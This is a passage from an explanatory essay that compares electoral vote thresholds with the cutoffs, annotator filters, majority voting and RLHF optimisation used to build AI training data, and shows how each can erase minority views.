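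Some supporters of a large party do the reverse and vote for a small ally to help it over the threshold, because the large party will need a coalition partner. In New Zealand, a party can also get past the threshold by winning a single constituency. Kaminski describes how large parties there help an ally win a constituency, even when the ally polls only 1 to 3 percent nationally.

Legislators can make merging more or less attractive through the cutoff they set for coalitions. Poland requires 8 percent from a coalition, and Hungary requires 10 percent from two parties running together and 15 percent from three or more. In Poland in 2015, an alliance of left-wing parties received 7.6 percent of the vote and won no seats, although a single party with the same vote would have qualified.

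Voters and parties often adapt only partly to a cutoff. In Poland's 1993 election, many conservative parties ran separately and fell below it, and two post-communist parties won 65.9 percent of the seats with 35.8 percent of the votes. Delemazure and colleagues reproduce data on German elections in which the share of lost votes rises steadily from 1970 to 2022, even though voters and politicians had decades to learn from earlier results. One remedy they propose is to let voters name a second choice in case their first falls below the cutoff.

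In annotation, this second effect is probably much weaker. Annotators usually don't choose their group and may not know they belong to one, so D's members can't merge with C or move their support to a larger group. A cutoff that removes D's judgements would then have its full mechanical effect.

### When few seats act as a threshold

Even without a legal threshold, having few seats to fill creates a cutoff. Election researchers call it the effective threshold and estimate it from two limits.

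The upper limit is the share above which a party is certain to win a seat. Janson (2018), in *Thresholds Quantifying Proportionality Criteria for Election Methods*, calls it the threshold of exclusion. Under D'Hondt, it is 1/(*M* + 1) in a district with *M* seats. In a ten-seat district, a party with more than an eleventh of the vote could fail to win a seat only if other parties took all ten, with at least as many votes behind each seat as the party has in total. Those votes and the party's own would add up to more than the total cast, so the party must win a seat.

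The lower limit is the smallest share that can win a seat if the other parties' votes happen to divide favourably. Taagepera (1998), in *Effective Magnitude and Effective Threshold*, puts it at about half the upper limit in practice. The effective threshold is the midpoint:

75% / (*M* + 1).

With ten seats, the effective threshold is 6.8 percent, halfway between 4.5 and 9.1 percent. Kaminski uses only the upper limit and therefore gives about 9 percent for the same district. D's 7 percent is very close to the midpoint, which fits the results in the previous section, where D got one of ten seats under Sainte-Laguë and none under D'Hondt. With five seats, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. With three seats, it is 18.8 percent, which is more than C's share.

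Cyprus elects six members of the European Parliament, for which the formula predicts a level of 10.7 percent. In 2004, one party won a seat there with 10.80 percent of the vote, and another, 37 votes behind, won none with 10.79 percent. Both were far above the legal threshold of 1.8 percent.

For a single seat, the formula gives 37.5 percent. Taagepera checked this against the British election of 1983 by finding the vote share at which the number of candidates who won with less equaled the number who lost with more. That share was about 39 percent in England and 37 percent in the rest of the United Kingdom, where more parties competed. In the US House elections of 1970, which had almost no third-party candidates, it was nearly 50 percent. An item that gets one yes-or-no label by majority vote resembles the American case.

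These results also show why the formula is only a rule of thumb. The Venice Commission's second *Report on the Thresholds and other Features of Electoral Systems which bar Parties from Access to Parliament* criticises it for ignoring the number of competing parties. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives the example of a party with 19.6 percent of the vote in a four-seat district. The party wins no seats if four other parties have 20.1 percent each, but it wins one if only three parties have 20.1 percent each and two smaller parties share the rest.

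A shortage of seats in a district also excludes small parties more gradually than a legal threshold does. Taagepera compares a national threshold of 5 percent with districts of 14 seats, for which the formula also gives 5 percent. Under the legal threshold, a party with 4.5 percent of the vote gets no seats, and a party with 5.5 percent gets about 5.5 percent of the seats. In the 14-seat districts, each party could expect around 2.5 percent of the seats.

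The estimate applies to a single district, not to the whole country. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective threshold in electoral systems* describes applying it nationally as a common mistake, even in highly regarded publications. The effective threshold in a four-seat district is 15 percent. But in a parliament of 400 members from 100 such districts, a party with 15 percent of the national vote will almost certainly win seats, because it will be stronger in some districts than in others.

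An annotation project that uses the same allocation for every item lacks that protection, as with the thousand identical batches in the previous section.

### Do thresholds produce stable government?

The usual argument for thresholds is that fewer parties make it easier to form a government and keep it in office. The best-known case cited for this is Germany's Weimar Republic, which had no threshold. Delemazure and colleagues count up to 15 parties in its parliament in 1930, and 16 governments and 8 elections in 13 years. Only five of those governments had a majority. West Germany adopted its nationwide 5 percent threshold in 1953. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, the idea came from a wish to limit the election of extremist groups.

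Delemazure and colleagues note that historians dispute how much the lack of a threshold contributed to the rise of the Nazis. A 5 percent threshold would have kept the Nazi party out of parliament in 1928, when it won 2.6 percent of the vote. But it won 18 percent in 1930, and from then on a threshold would have increased its share of seats. In July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together had more than half the vote, so no threshold could have given the other parties a majority. The case for a threshold therefore depends on whether keeping the Nazi party out of parliament in the 1920s would have stopped it from growing, which we cannot tell from election results.

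Comparisons between countries give the argument some support. Kaminski reports that cabinets tend not to last as long when they have more partners, when those partners are further apart ideologically, and when parliament is more fragmented. Thresholds reduce the number of parties in parliament, partly by excluding those that fall short. In Germany in 2025, for example, the government would have needed another partner if BSW had passed the threshold.

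But the effect on stability is indirect, and many countries do not fit the pattern. Israel raised its threshold in stages from 1 percent before 1988 to 3.25 percent after 2014, then held five elections between 2019 and 2022. Kaminski lists Israel, Bulgaria and the Netherlands as countries with long runs of inconclusive elections, although Bulgaria has a 4 percent threshold and the Netherlands has none. In Scandinavia, minority governments often survive by finding support for each bill separately. A threshold also does not reduce the ideological distance between the remaining parties, and it may remove a small party that could have worked with either side.

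Kaminski also cites the political scientists John Carey and Simon Hix, who argued in 2011 that electoral systems have a "sweet spot". They compared 609 elections in 81 countries between 1945 and 2006 and found that going from one seat per district to about six brought most of the improvement in proportionality. Districts of about that size also produced fewer parties and simpler coalitions than much larger districts.

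Their finding suggests that a country can gain some stability without giving up much representation. But it is about small districts, which disadvantage small parties gradually and let them win where they are strong. It is weaker evidence for a legal cutoff, which removes a party everywhere at once. The finding also relies on a measure of proportionality for the whole electorate. In a six-seat district, the effective threshold is 10.7 percent, so a party with D's support, spread evenly over the country, could lose nearly all its representation while the overall measure hardly changed.

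All of these comparisons are also weakened by the fact that countries choose their own rules. Large parties benefit from thresholds and usually have the votes to pass them. A country with a few strong parties may therefore adopt a high threshold and have stable governments, even if the threshold contributed nothing. Conversely, if countries with unstable parliaments raise their thresholds in response, a useful threshold will look ineffective. Kaminski calls this problem a weakness of the whole field.

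Better comparisons are possible when many similar places change their rules at different times. Kaminski describes a study of Swiss cantons, 18 of which adopted proportional representation at different times between 1890 and 1950. It found that turnout rose by 14 percentage points on average. A similar study of thresholds and government stability would need comparable parliaments that introduced a cutoff at different times. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that thresholds reduce fragmentation, but much less certain how many more months or years of stable government they bring for a given number of lost votes.

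### Stability and equal votes in court

Judges have had to decide whether a gain in stability justifies ignoring some people's votes. In Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey, the European Court of Human Rights considered Turkey's 10 percent threshold. The applicants stood in Şırnak province in 2002. Their party won about 46 percent of the vote there but only 6 percent nationally, so it got no seats. In 2008, the court called the threshold excessive but found, by 13 votes to 4, that it did not violate the right to free elections. The judges accepted the aim of avoiding a fragmented parliament and gave weight to the ways around the rule, such as standing as an independent. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommends a threshold of no more than 3 percent.

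Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied a stricter test. It holds that any threshold makes votes unequal, so the legislature has to show that the elected body needs it to function. The court has long accepted 5 percent for the federal parliament, the Bundestag, which has to elect a chancellor and support a government. In 2011, it struck down the same threshold for Germany's seats in the European Parliament, where no government depends on a stable majority in the same way. The legislature then set a 3 percent threshold, which the court struck down in 2014. In the European election that followed, seven parties with between 0.6 and 1.5 percent of the German vote won one seat each.

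By this reasoning, a cutoff needs a purpose specific to the body that uses it. A trained model does not have to keep a cabinet in office, so a developer would have to name some other kind of stability to justify a cutoff in the same way.

Even for the Bundestag, the court has limited how far the threshold may go. When voters challenge an election result, the Bundestag leaves it to the court to decide whether the 5 percent rule is constitutional. A 2023 reform abolished an exemption for parties that win at least three constituencies, and the court reinstated it in 2024. Without the exemption, the CSU, which runs only in Bavaria, could have lost all its seats by falling slightly below 5 percent nationally. The judges concluded that excluding the CSU was not necessary for parliament to function, because the party sits in a joint parliamentary group with the CDU.

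## Where do annotation pipelines apply cutoffs, and whom do they remove?

Most annotation cutoffs are quality controls on individual annotators or items. They depend on how often an annotator agrees with others, how much work the annotator has done, or how many ratings an item has. Unlike an electoral threshold, they affect groups only indirectly, so a small group may lose its influence or keep it.

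### How common filtering is

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of the 298 in which people had labelled or written the text, 15 percent reported discarding items, most often because annotators disagreed about them, and 13 percent reported removing annotators. A larger share, 26 percent, screened people before they started, typically by requiring a certain number of completed tasks and a high acceptance rate (the share of their past work that clients had approved).

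*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent count and gives higher figures. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language processing. The papers reported filtering after collection for 28.1 percent of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 23.9 percent from 2022 to 2025. This category is broader, since it includes attention checks. It is also hard to apply, as two people reading the same papers agreed about it in only 66 percent of cases, so the small decline may not be meaningful.

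Projects seem to filter annotations at least as often when disagreement is to be expected. Among research papers that used crowdworkers, 72 percent of those on subjective topics such as hate speech and humour reported filtering or validating the annotations, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. Some projects may filter without reporting it. Companies publish too little about their preference data for a similar count.

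### Cutoffs on people

Some projects remove annotators who agree too little with the rest. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality. The creators of three datasets excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others, and the creators of 18 selected annotators for their consistency with experts. Romberg and colleagues object to the first practice because it treats diversity as error.

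The cutoff can be very mild. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset from 1,484 annotators chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. Pei and Jurgens removed one person, who scored below 0.1 on MACE, a reliability measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Low agreement is good evidence of poor work when the answers can be checked. For *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022), crowdworkers scored sentences with and without errors, and the researchers removed anyone who did not give the correct sentences significantly higher scores. Most of those removed also had scores that correlated negatively with everyone else's. They were probably careless, since it's hard to see their scores as a minority view of English grammar.

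Offensiveness ratings have no such answer key. POPQUORN includes new ratings for comments from an older dataset. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the original scores, but the correlations for Black and Asian annotators were only about 0.4. Some of the gap may be noise, because averages from smaller groups are less reliable. Still, a developer who used the original scores to test new annotators would probably fail Black and Asian annotators at a higher rate than White ones.

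Pipelines could also require a minimum amount of work. Published examples of dropping annotators with too few labels in the dataset itself are hard to find. The closest common practice is the past-task requirement that Klie and colleagues counted. Anthropic's selection of the most prolific workers in 2022 was similar. Such rules exclude newcomers and occasional workers, so they reduce a group's share if its members are more likely to be either.

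The acceptance rate that often goes with this requirement also depends on agreement, because a client may reject answers that differ from the expected ones. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes data workers who give the answers they think a client wants, for fear of losing pay. This resembles the psychological effect of an electoral threshold. D's members can't join a larger group, but they can give that group's answers. They then remain in the dataset, so counting removed annotators doesn't reveal that their views are missing.

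### Cutoffs on items and on groups

Researchers also set a minimum number of ratings per item. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) took three ratings per item from POPQUORN, using only annotators who had disclosed their demographic details, and excluded items with fewer than three ratings left. This removed one of 3,718 emails and none of 1,500 comments. Limiting each item to three ratings removed much more data, leaving 45 percent of the email ratings overall and between 34 and 56 percent in different demographic categories. The range was wide because some categories were extremely rare.

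A minimum can also apply to the number of dissenting annotators. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) built test sets from data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They kept only items with more than three annotations. For the sets meant to contain real disagreement, at least two annotators had to differ from the majority, since a single dissenter may have been careless. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it also excludes much of the dissent from small groups. Suppose only D's members, who are 7 percent of annotators, consider certain answers harmful. With five random raters, about 30 percent of these items would have at least one dissenter, but only 4 percent would have at least two.

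The strictest rule would keep only unanimous items. Klie and colleagues found 29 publications that filtered by agreement, but their figures do not show how many required unanimity. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an example in which three annotators labelled each of 15,000 comments for online attacks. All three agreed on 49.4 percent, so a unanimity rule would have removed about 7,600 comments. Under such a rule, a view that only D holds is kept only when every rater belongs to D. With five random raters, that happens on fewer than two items in a million.

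Cutoffs on demographic categories most resemble an electoral threshold because they depend directly on a group's size. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed judgements about sexism in tweets from 725 annotators. They merged 45 countries into five regions, which reduced the demographic combinations from 266 to 117. They then excluded traits shared by less than 2 percent of annotators, such as Middle Eastern ethnicity, which only three annotators had. They also dropped most combinations with a single annotator, leaving 56 combinations.

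The 2 percent rule alone removed 69 people, or 9.5 percent of the annotators. A category below 2 percent can have at most 14 members here, so the rule must have removed at least five categories. Mohammadi and colleagues applied it to a statistical analysis, where estimates for very small groups are unreliable, rather than to training data. But they also used the 56 remaining combinations as personas for language models to imitate, so the excluded groups were missing from that experiment too. Pei and Jurgens likewise left 16 of 262 annotators out of a statistical analysis because those annotators' categories were too rare.

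Merging categories keeps everyone in the data but can hide differences between the merged groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) divides POPQUORN's offensiveness raters by race into a minority of 65 and a majority of 197. In Pei and Jurgens's analysis of the same ratings, Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did on a five-point scale, while Hispanic annotators rated them about 0.30 points less offensive. If a merged category contained equal numbers of Black and Hispanic annotators, these differences would almost cancel out, and the category's average rating would be close to the White majority's.

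### How three filters score an annotator

Many filters use only the labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them: MACE, CrowdTruth and average Cohen's kappa. Each scores every annotator, and a developer can then remove those with the lowest scores.

To see how the scores treat a minority, suppose 100 annotators judge the same 100 chatbot answers, and seven of them belong to group D. The other 93 all call the same 20 answers harmful. D's members all call those 20 and the same 30 others harmful. A 101st annotator clicks "not harmful" every time without reading.

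MACE assumes that each item has one true label. On any item, an annotator either gives the true label or spams, which means choosing a label by habit. An annotator's competence is the probability of not spamming. The true labels and habits are not observed, so MACE estimates them, along with the competence scores, from the annotators' answers.

Because 93 annotators agree, the program treats their answers as correct. It then counts D's members as wrong on 30 of the 80 "not harmful" items, and the model can attribute those errors only to spam. The best fit is a person who clicks "harmful" out of habit 37.5 percent of the time, which gives a competence of 0.625. A careful annotator with a stricter view of harm therefore gets the same score as a careless one with that habit.

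Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and corrects for chance. If *o* is the proportion of items on which they agree and *e* is the proportion expected by chance, kappa is

(*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

A member of D agrees with a member of the majority on 70 percent of items. Chance would produce 50 percent agreement, because D's members call half the items harmful. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The filter computes each annotator's kappa with every other annotator and averages the results. A member of D has a kappa of 0.4 with each of the 93 majority members, 1 with each of the six other members of D, and 0 with the clicker, for an average of 0.43.

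CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two measures of similarity. One compares the annotator with every other annotator individually, and the other compares them with everyone else's combined answers on each item. Both give less weight to items on which annotators disagree. The first also gives less weight to annotators with low scores, so the program recalculates everything until the scores settle.

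The allowance for ambiguity barely helps D's members, because an item on which 94 of 101 people agree looks clear. Before weighting, D's members score about 0.72 on each measure, so their product is just over 0.5. Weighting changes the scores slightly but not their order.

| Annotator | MACE competence | CrowdTruth score, before weighting | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
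| Member of D | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Always "not harmful" | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

If the developer removes only the lowest scorer, they remove the clicker under MACE and kappa, but a member of D under CrowdTruth. If they remove the lowest eight, they remove the clicker and everyone in D under all three methods.

Removing people who score below a fixed minimum can be safer than removing a fixed number of people. The cutoff of 0.1 that Pei and Jurgens used for MACE would keep all seven members of D and remove the clicker.

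Group size affects the scores only by changing how many people give the same answers. If D had 40 of the 100 members and they answered exactly as before, their average kappa would rise from 0.43 to 0.63, even though their work would be no better.

### A test with known spammers

To test the filters, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets with several ratings per item that still included the annotators the original researchers had identified as spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. Most of the others had no record of spammers or had lost the data. POPQUORN did not qualify because its creators had removed only one person. In another dataset, the only person removed had labelled eight items.

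| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harmful language, for AI safety | Crowdworkers' views of their work |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Identified as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Items, each answered by everyone | 350 | 16 |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each method's score and removed more and more of them from the bottom. They also removed annotators at random. At each step, they measured how accurately the method separated spammers from genuine annotators, how much variety remained in the labels, and how far the labels moved from those of the genuine annotators.

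Removing nobody is about 85 percent accurate on DICES-350 and 81 percent on the MTurk survey, because most annotators are genuine. A filter can do better only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. On the MTurk survey, no method ever did better. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better while they removed fewer than 10 percent of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4 percent, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

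Removing more people moved the labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the difference between the average labels of the remaining annotators and the genuine annotators on each item. On the MTurk survey, this difference hardly changed while the filters removed less than 5 percent of annotators, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. A second measure, which compares the full spread of answers, eventually worsened on the MTurk survey but fluctuated on DICES-350.

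The filters also reduced the variety of answers, which Fleisig and colleagues measured partly by entropy. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are spread evenly over the options. All three filters generally lowered it, CrowdTruth most of all, while random removal did not. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5 percent of annotators. Since 15 to 19 percent were spammers, this would leave most spammers in the data.

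The filters performed poorly partly because real spammers don't behave as expected. Most gave answers indistinguishable from those of genuine annotators. The rest gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas filters based on agreement are better at finding people who answer erratically.

Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with simulated spammers. MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa all worked well against people who clicked at random. Against people who always chose the most common answer, MACE was perfectly accurate on DICES-350, but CrowdTruth and kappa were no better than removing nobody. All three failed against them on the MTurk survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. MACE treated that answer as correct, so people who always chose it seemed perfectly competent.

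Kappa could be used to identify the clicker in the earlier example, but it failed in this simulation. Fleisig and colleagues explain that when genuine annotators often disagree, a person who always picks the most common answer agrees with others relatively often. Their simulation also included many such clickers, who agreed with one another.

Munir and colleagues argue that statistical models mistake differing views for error. The results support this for these three filters, especially when developers remove more than a few percent of annotators. But the study used only two datasets, and the original researchers may have misidentified some of the spammers. In both datasets, everyone answered every item, which is unusual, and annotators' scores are probably less reliable when they have fewer items in common. Fleisig and colleagues also did not report which demographic groups the removed annotators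 came from, so the study shows that dissent was lost, but not that a particular group was.

They recommend using information beyond the labels, such as time spent on a task and answers to test questions. This protects a minority only if the test questions have answers that no reasonable person would dispute. A developer could also show annotators the same item twice. A member of D with a firm view would give the same answer both times, but so would someone who always clicks "not harmful", so this check can't replace the others.

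### When a small group survives

An annotator group of 3 percent passes an agreement filter easily if its members answer as most people do, but a much larger group can lose many members if they often disagree with the rest. A demographic cutoff like the one Mohammadi and colleagues used removes a rare group even if its members agree with everyone, just as a 5 percent electoral threshold excludes a party with 3 percent of the vote whatever its policies are.

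Groups are rarely as united as D is in the example. Suppose only three of its seven members hold the stricter view of harm, and the other four answer like the majority. If an agreement filter removes those three, D has four annotators left. If the developer then notices that D is too small and recruits three replacements who pass the same filter, D is back to 7 percent of the annotators, but nobody who holds the stricter view is left.

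## Why can a modest majority end up deciding everything?

Filters and cutoffs reduce a group's influence by removing its members or their answers. A group can also lose nearly all its influence while every member stays in the data, because some ways of combining judgements keep only the winning side's view. Majority voting does this for each item, and the training that follows can do it again for the whole model.

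### One label per item

Suppose 20 percent of annotators would call a certain kind of answer harmful and the other 80 percent would not. Three random annotators rate each example, and the developer keeps the majority's verdict. The 20 percent decide the label only when they supply at least two of the three raters. If *p* is their share of the annotators, they supply exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³. Together, these come to

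3*p*² − 2*p*³,

or 10.4 percent when *p* is 0.2. With five raters per item, the figure falls to 5.8 percent.

| Raters per item | Items won by a 7 percent view | By a 20 percent view | By a 40 percent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 21.3% |

With one randomly chosen rater per item, each view's share of the labels matches its share of the population on average. With more raters, a minority view wins an item only when its holders happen to outnumber the majority in the sample. This happens less often as the sample grows, because larger samples resemble the population more closely. A developer who pays for extra raters to make the labels more reliable therefore also reduces the minority's share of the labels.

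When items have a correct answer, developers want the majority to decide. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) builds on a 2016 result that the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows, under certain conditions on their skill. But majority voting removes minority views along with mistakes because it doesn't distinguish between them. Extra raters help a minority if the method estimates each group's view separately. In the simulations for *NUTMEG*, which takes that approach, smaller groups needed more annotations per item before the method could recover their opinions.

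Majority voting is common where opinions differ. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets on hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 48 used a simple majority rule, 27 brought in additional annotators to settle disagreements, and nine discarded disputed items.

Majority voting favours whichever group is largest, so the views it removes depend on who is in the annotator pool. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. This was less true of women, White people, graduates and members of Generation Z, who were the majority in their categories. Munir and colleagues conclude from their literature review that majority voting typically favours a Western, White and male perspective. That may hold for many datasets, but women outnumbered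 men among the annotators in the 2026 paper.

### How 7 percent can have as much power as 27 percent

Some projects have the same panel rate every item, so a minority can't outnumber the other raters on an item by chance. A group's power then depends on which alliances it can form, which may have little to do with its size.

Suppose groups A, B, C and D have 50, 27, 16 and 7 of the 100 seats on a panel. Each group's members always vote alike, and a label needs more than half the votes. For each group, the Banzhaf index counts the winning alliances that would lose if that group left.

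A has a majority with any partner, while B, C and D together have exactly 50 votes, one too few. This makes seven winning alliances: A with one of the others (three ways), with two of them (three ways), or with all three. All seven would lose without A, while B, C and D are each essential only as A's sole partner. A is therefore essential seven times and each of the others once, which gives A 70 percent of the power and the others 10 percent each, even though B is almost four times the size of D.

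Moving a single seat between A and B changes these figures completely.

| Seats of A, B, C and D | Power of A | Power of B, C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 28, 16, 7 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 50, 27, 16, 7 | 70% | 10% |
| 51, 26, 16, 7 | 100% | 0% |

The 10 percent cutoff discussed earlier would also give A all the power, because removing D raised A's share from 50 to 53.8 percent.

Real groups are rarely so united. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups of raters, defined by gender, ethnicity or politics. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. When members of a group disagree this much, majorities often form across group lines, so the Banzhaf figures describe an extreme case.

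### Does it help to keep the disagreement?

A developer can avoid majority voting by training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this on HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. The test set contained 950 disputed posts. On 405 of these, or 42.6 percent, the annotators differed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

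Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which keep the proportion of annotators who chose each label, such as two thirds for hate speech and one third for offensive. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

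| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions matching a minority annotator on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts | 71% | 65% | 50% |

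Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts. Soft labels made no significant difference, and the per-annotator model did worse, especially on posts labelled offensive. Its main advantage was that it was less confident when wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they collect annotations, for example by using a graduated scale of harm.

However, the accuracy figures are a poor test of whether the alternatives help minorities. They appear to measure agreement with the majority's label. If so, a model that reproduces a dissenter's view is counted as wrong. The share of predictions that match a minority annotator is more informative, and it hardly differed between the models. The per-annotator model may have done poorly on this measure because averaging its outputs recombines the annotators' views, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

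With three raters per post, a lone dissenter may also have misread the post. To check this, the researchers compared the words annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. For 58 percent of the pairs who disagreed over whether to label a post hateful or offensive, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Many annotators therefore seem to have noticed the same words but judged them differently.

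Ali and colleagues found a clearer benefit from keeping disagreement. Their full comparison covered seven language models and five ways of merging the toxicity ratings.

| How the ratings were merged | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

The amount of data may explain some of these differences. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers, while requiring unanimity would leave about one answer in seven. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both give each answer a single rating.

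But a toxicity score does not measure how well a model's answers fit each group's judgements. GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, assigned the scores and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Male raters in this study considered the same answers 18 percent less toxic than female raters did. A method that gave extra weight to the strictest raters could lower toxicity while moving the model away from everyone else's judgements. Testing representation would require comparing each model's behaviour with each group's ratings, and Ali and colleagues did not report such a comparison for the five methods.

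### From a narrow lead to near certainty

After developers merge the annotators' judgements into a reward model, they train the chatbot to score well on it. This can make the chatbot give a narrowly preferred answer almost every time, even if the reward model recorded the annotators' split exactly.

The standard reward model described earlier, called the Bradley–Terry model, predicts annotators' choices from *d*, the first answer's score minus the second's. Let *p* now stand for the majority's share of annotators. If the majority prefers the first answer, the best-fitting *d* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. At 60 percent support, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and *d* is about 0.41.

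Optimisation raises the model's expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the model it started as. The penalty is usually a number *b* multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the trained model gives the majority's answer with probability *q*. Training then maximises

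*qd* − *b*[*q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*))].

For each small increase in *q*, the reward rises at the rate *d* and the penalty at the rate *b* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). At the best value of *q* the two rates are equal, so the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) are e^(d/b). Substituting the value of *d* gives the odds of the majority's answer as

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*b*).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved a general version of this for RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's answer.

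| Support among annotators | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a *b* between 0.01 and 0.1, the range in which modest majorities decide almost everything. With no penalty, any majority decides everything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny change in opinion can then completely reverse the model's behaviour.

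Optimisation can also magnify the effect of earlier steps, such as a cutoff. Suppose A prefers one answer and B, C and D prefer another. With everyone included, support is 50 to 50 and the model gives each answer half the time. If a cutoff removes D, A's share rises to about 54 percent (50/93). At *b* = 0.1, the model then gives A's answer 82 percent of the time.

Developers have good reasons to keep *b* small. If 95 percent of annotators prefer a sound answer to a careless one, a model trained with *b* = 1 would still give the careless answer 5 percent of the time. Much disagreement may also be noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and note that researchers attribute much of it to random error. Strengthening the majority helps in such cases. But a single *b* applies to every question, so a setting that removes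 careless answers also removes minority opinions.

Majority voting before this step strengthens the effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce annotators' preferences to majority labels before fitting the reward model. With three raters per comparison, a view with 60 percent support wins 64.8 percent of the labels. At *b* = 0.5, the model then gives the majority's answer 77 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. With a very large panel, nearly every label goes to the majority, and the reward model can no longer distinguish 60 percent support from unanimity.

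The result also depends on the starting model, which rarely gives two answers equally often. Training multiplies the starting model's odds by those in the formula. If the model gives the majority's answer only 1 percent of the time, 60 percent support raises that to 37 percent at *b* = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives almost only one answer and training leaves it that way. Most annotators may prefer the answer that disappears.

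### When there are more than two answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a standard reward model trained on conflicting preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Under this rule, a majority's favourite can lose when there are three or more answers.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, the reward model's scores put the answers in the same order as their real win rates. The model's average predicted win rate for each answer has to equal the real one, since otherwise changing that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher scores also have higher real win rates.

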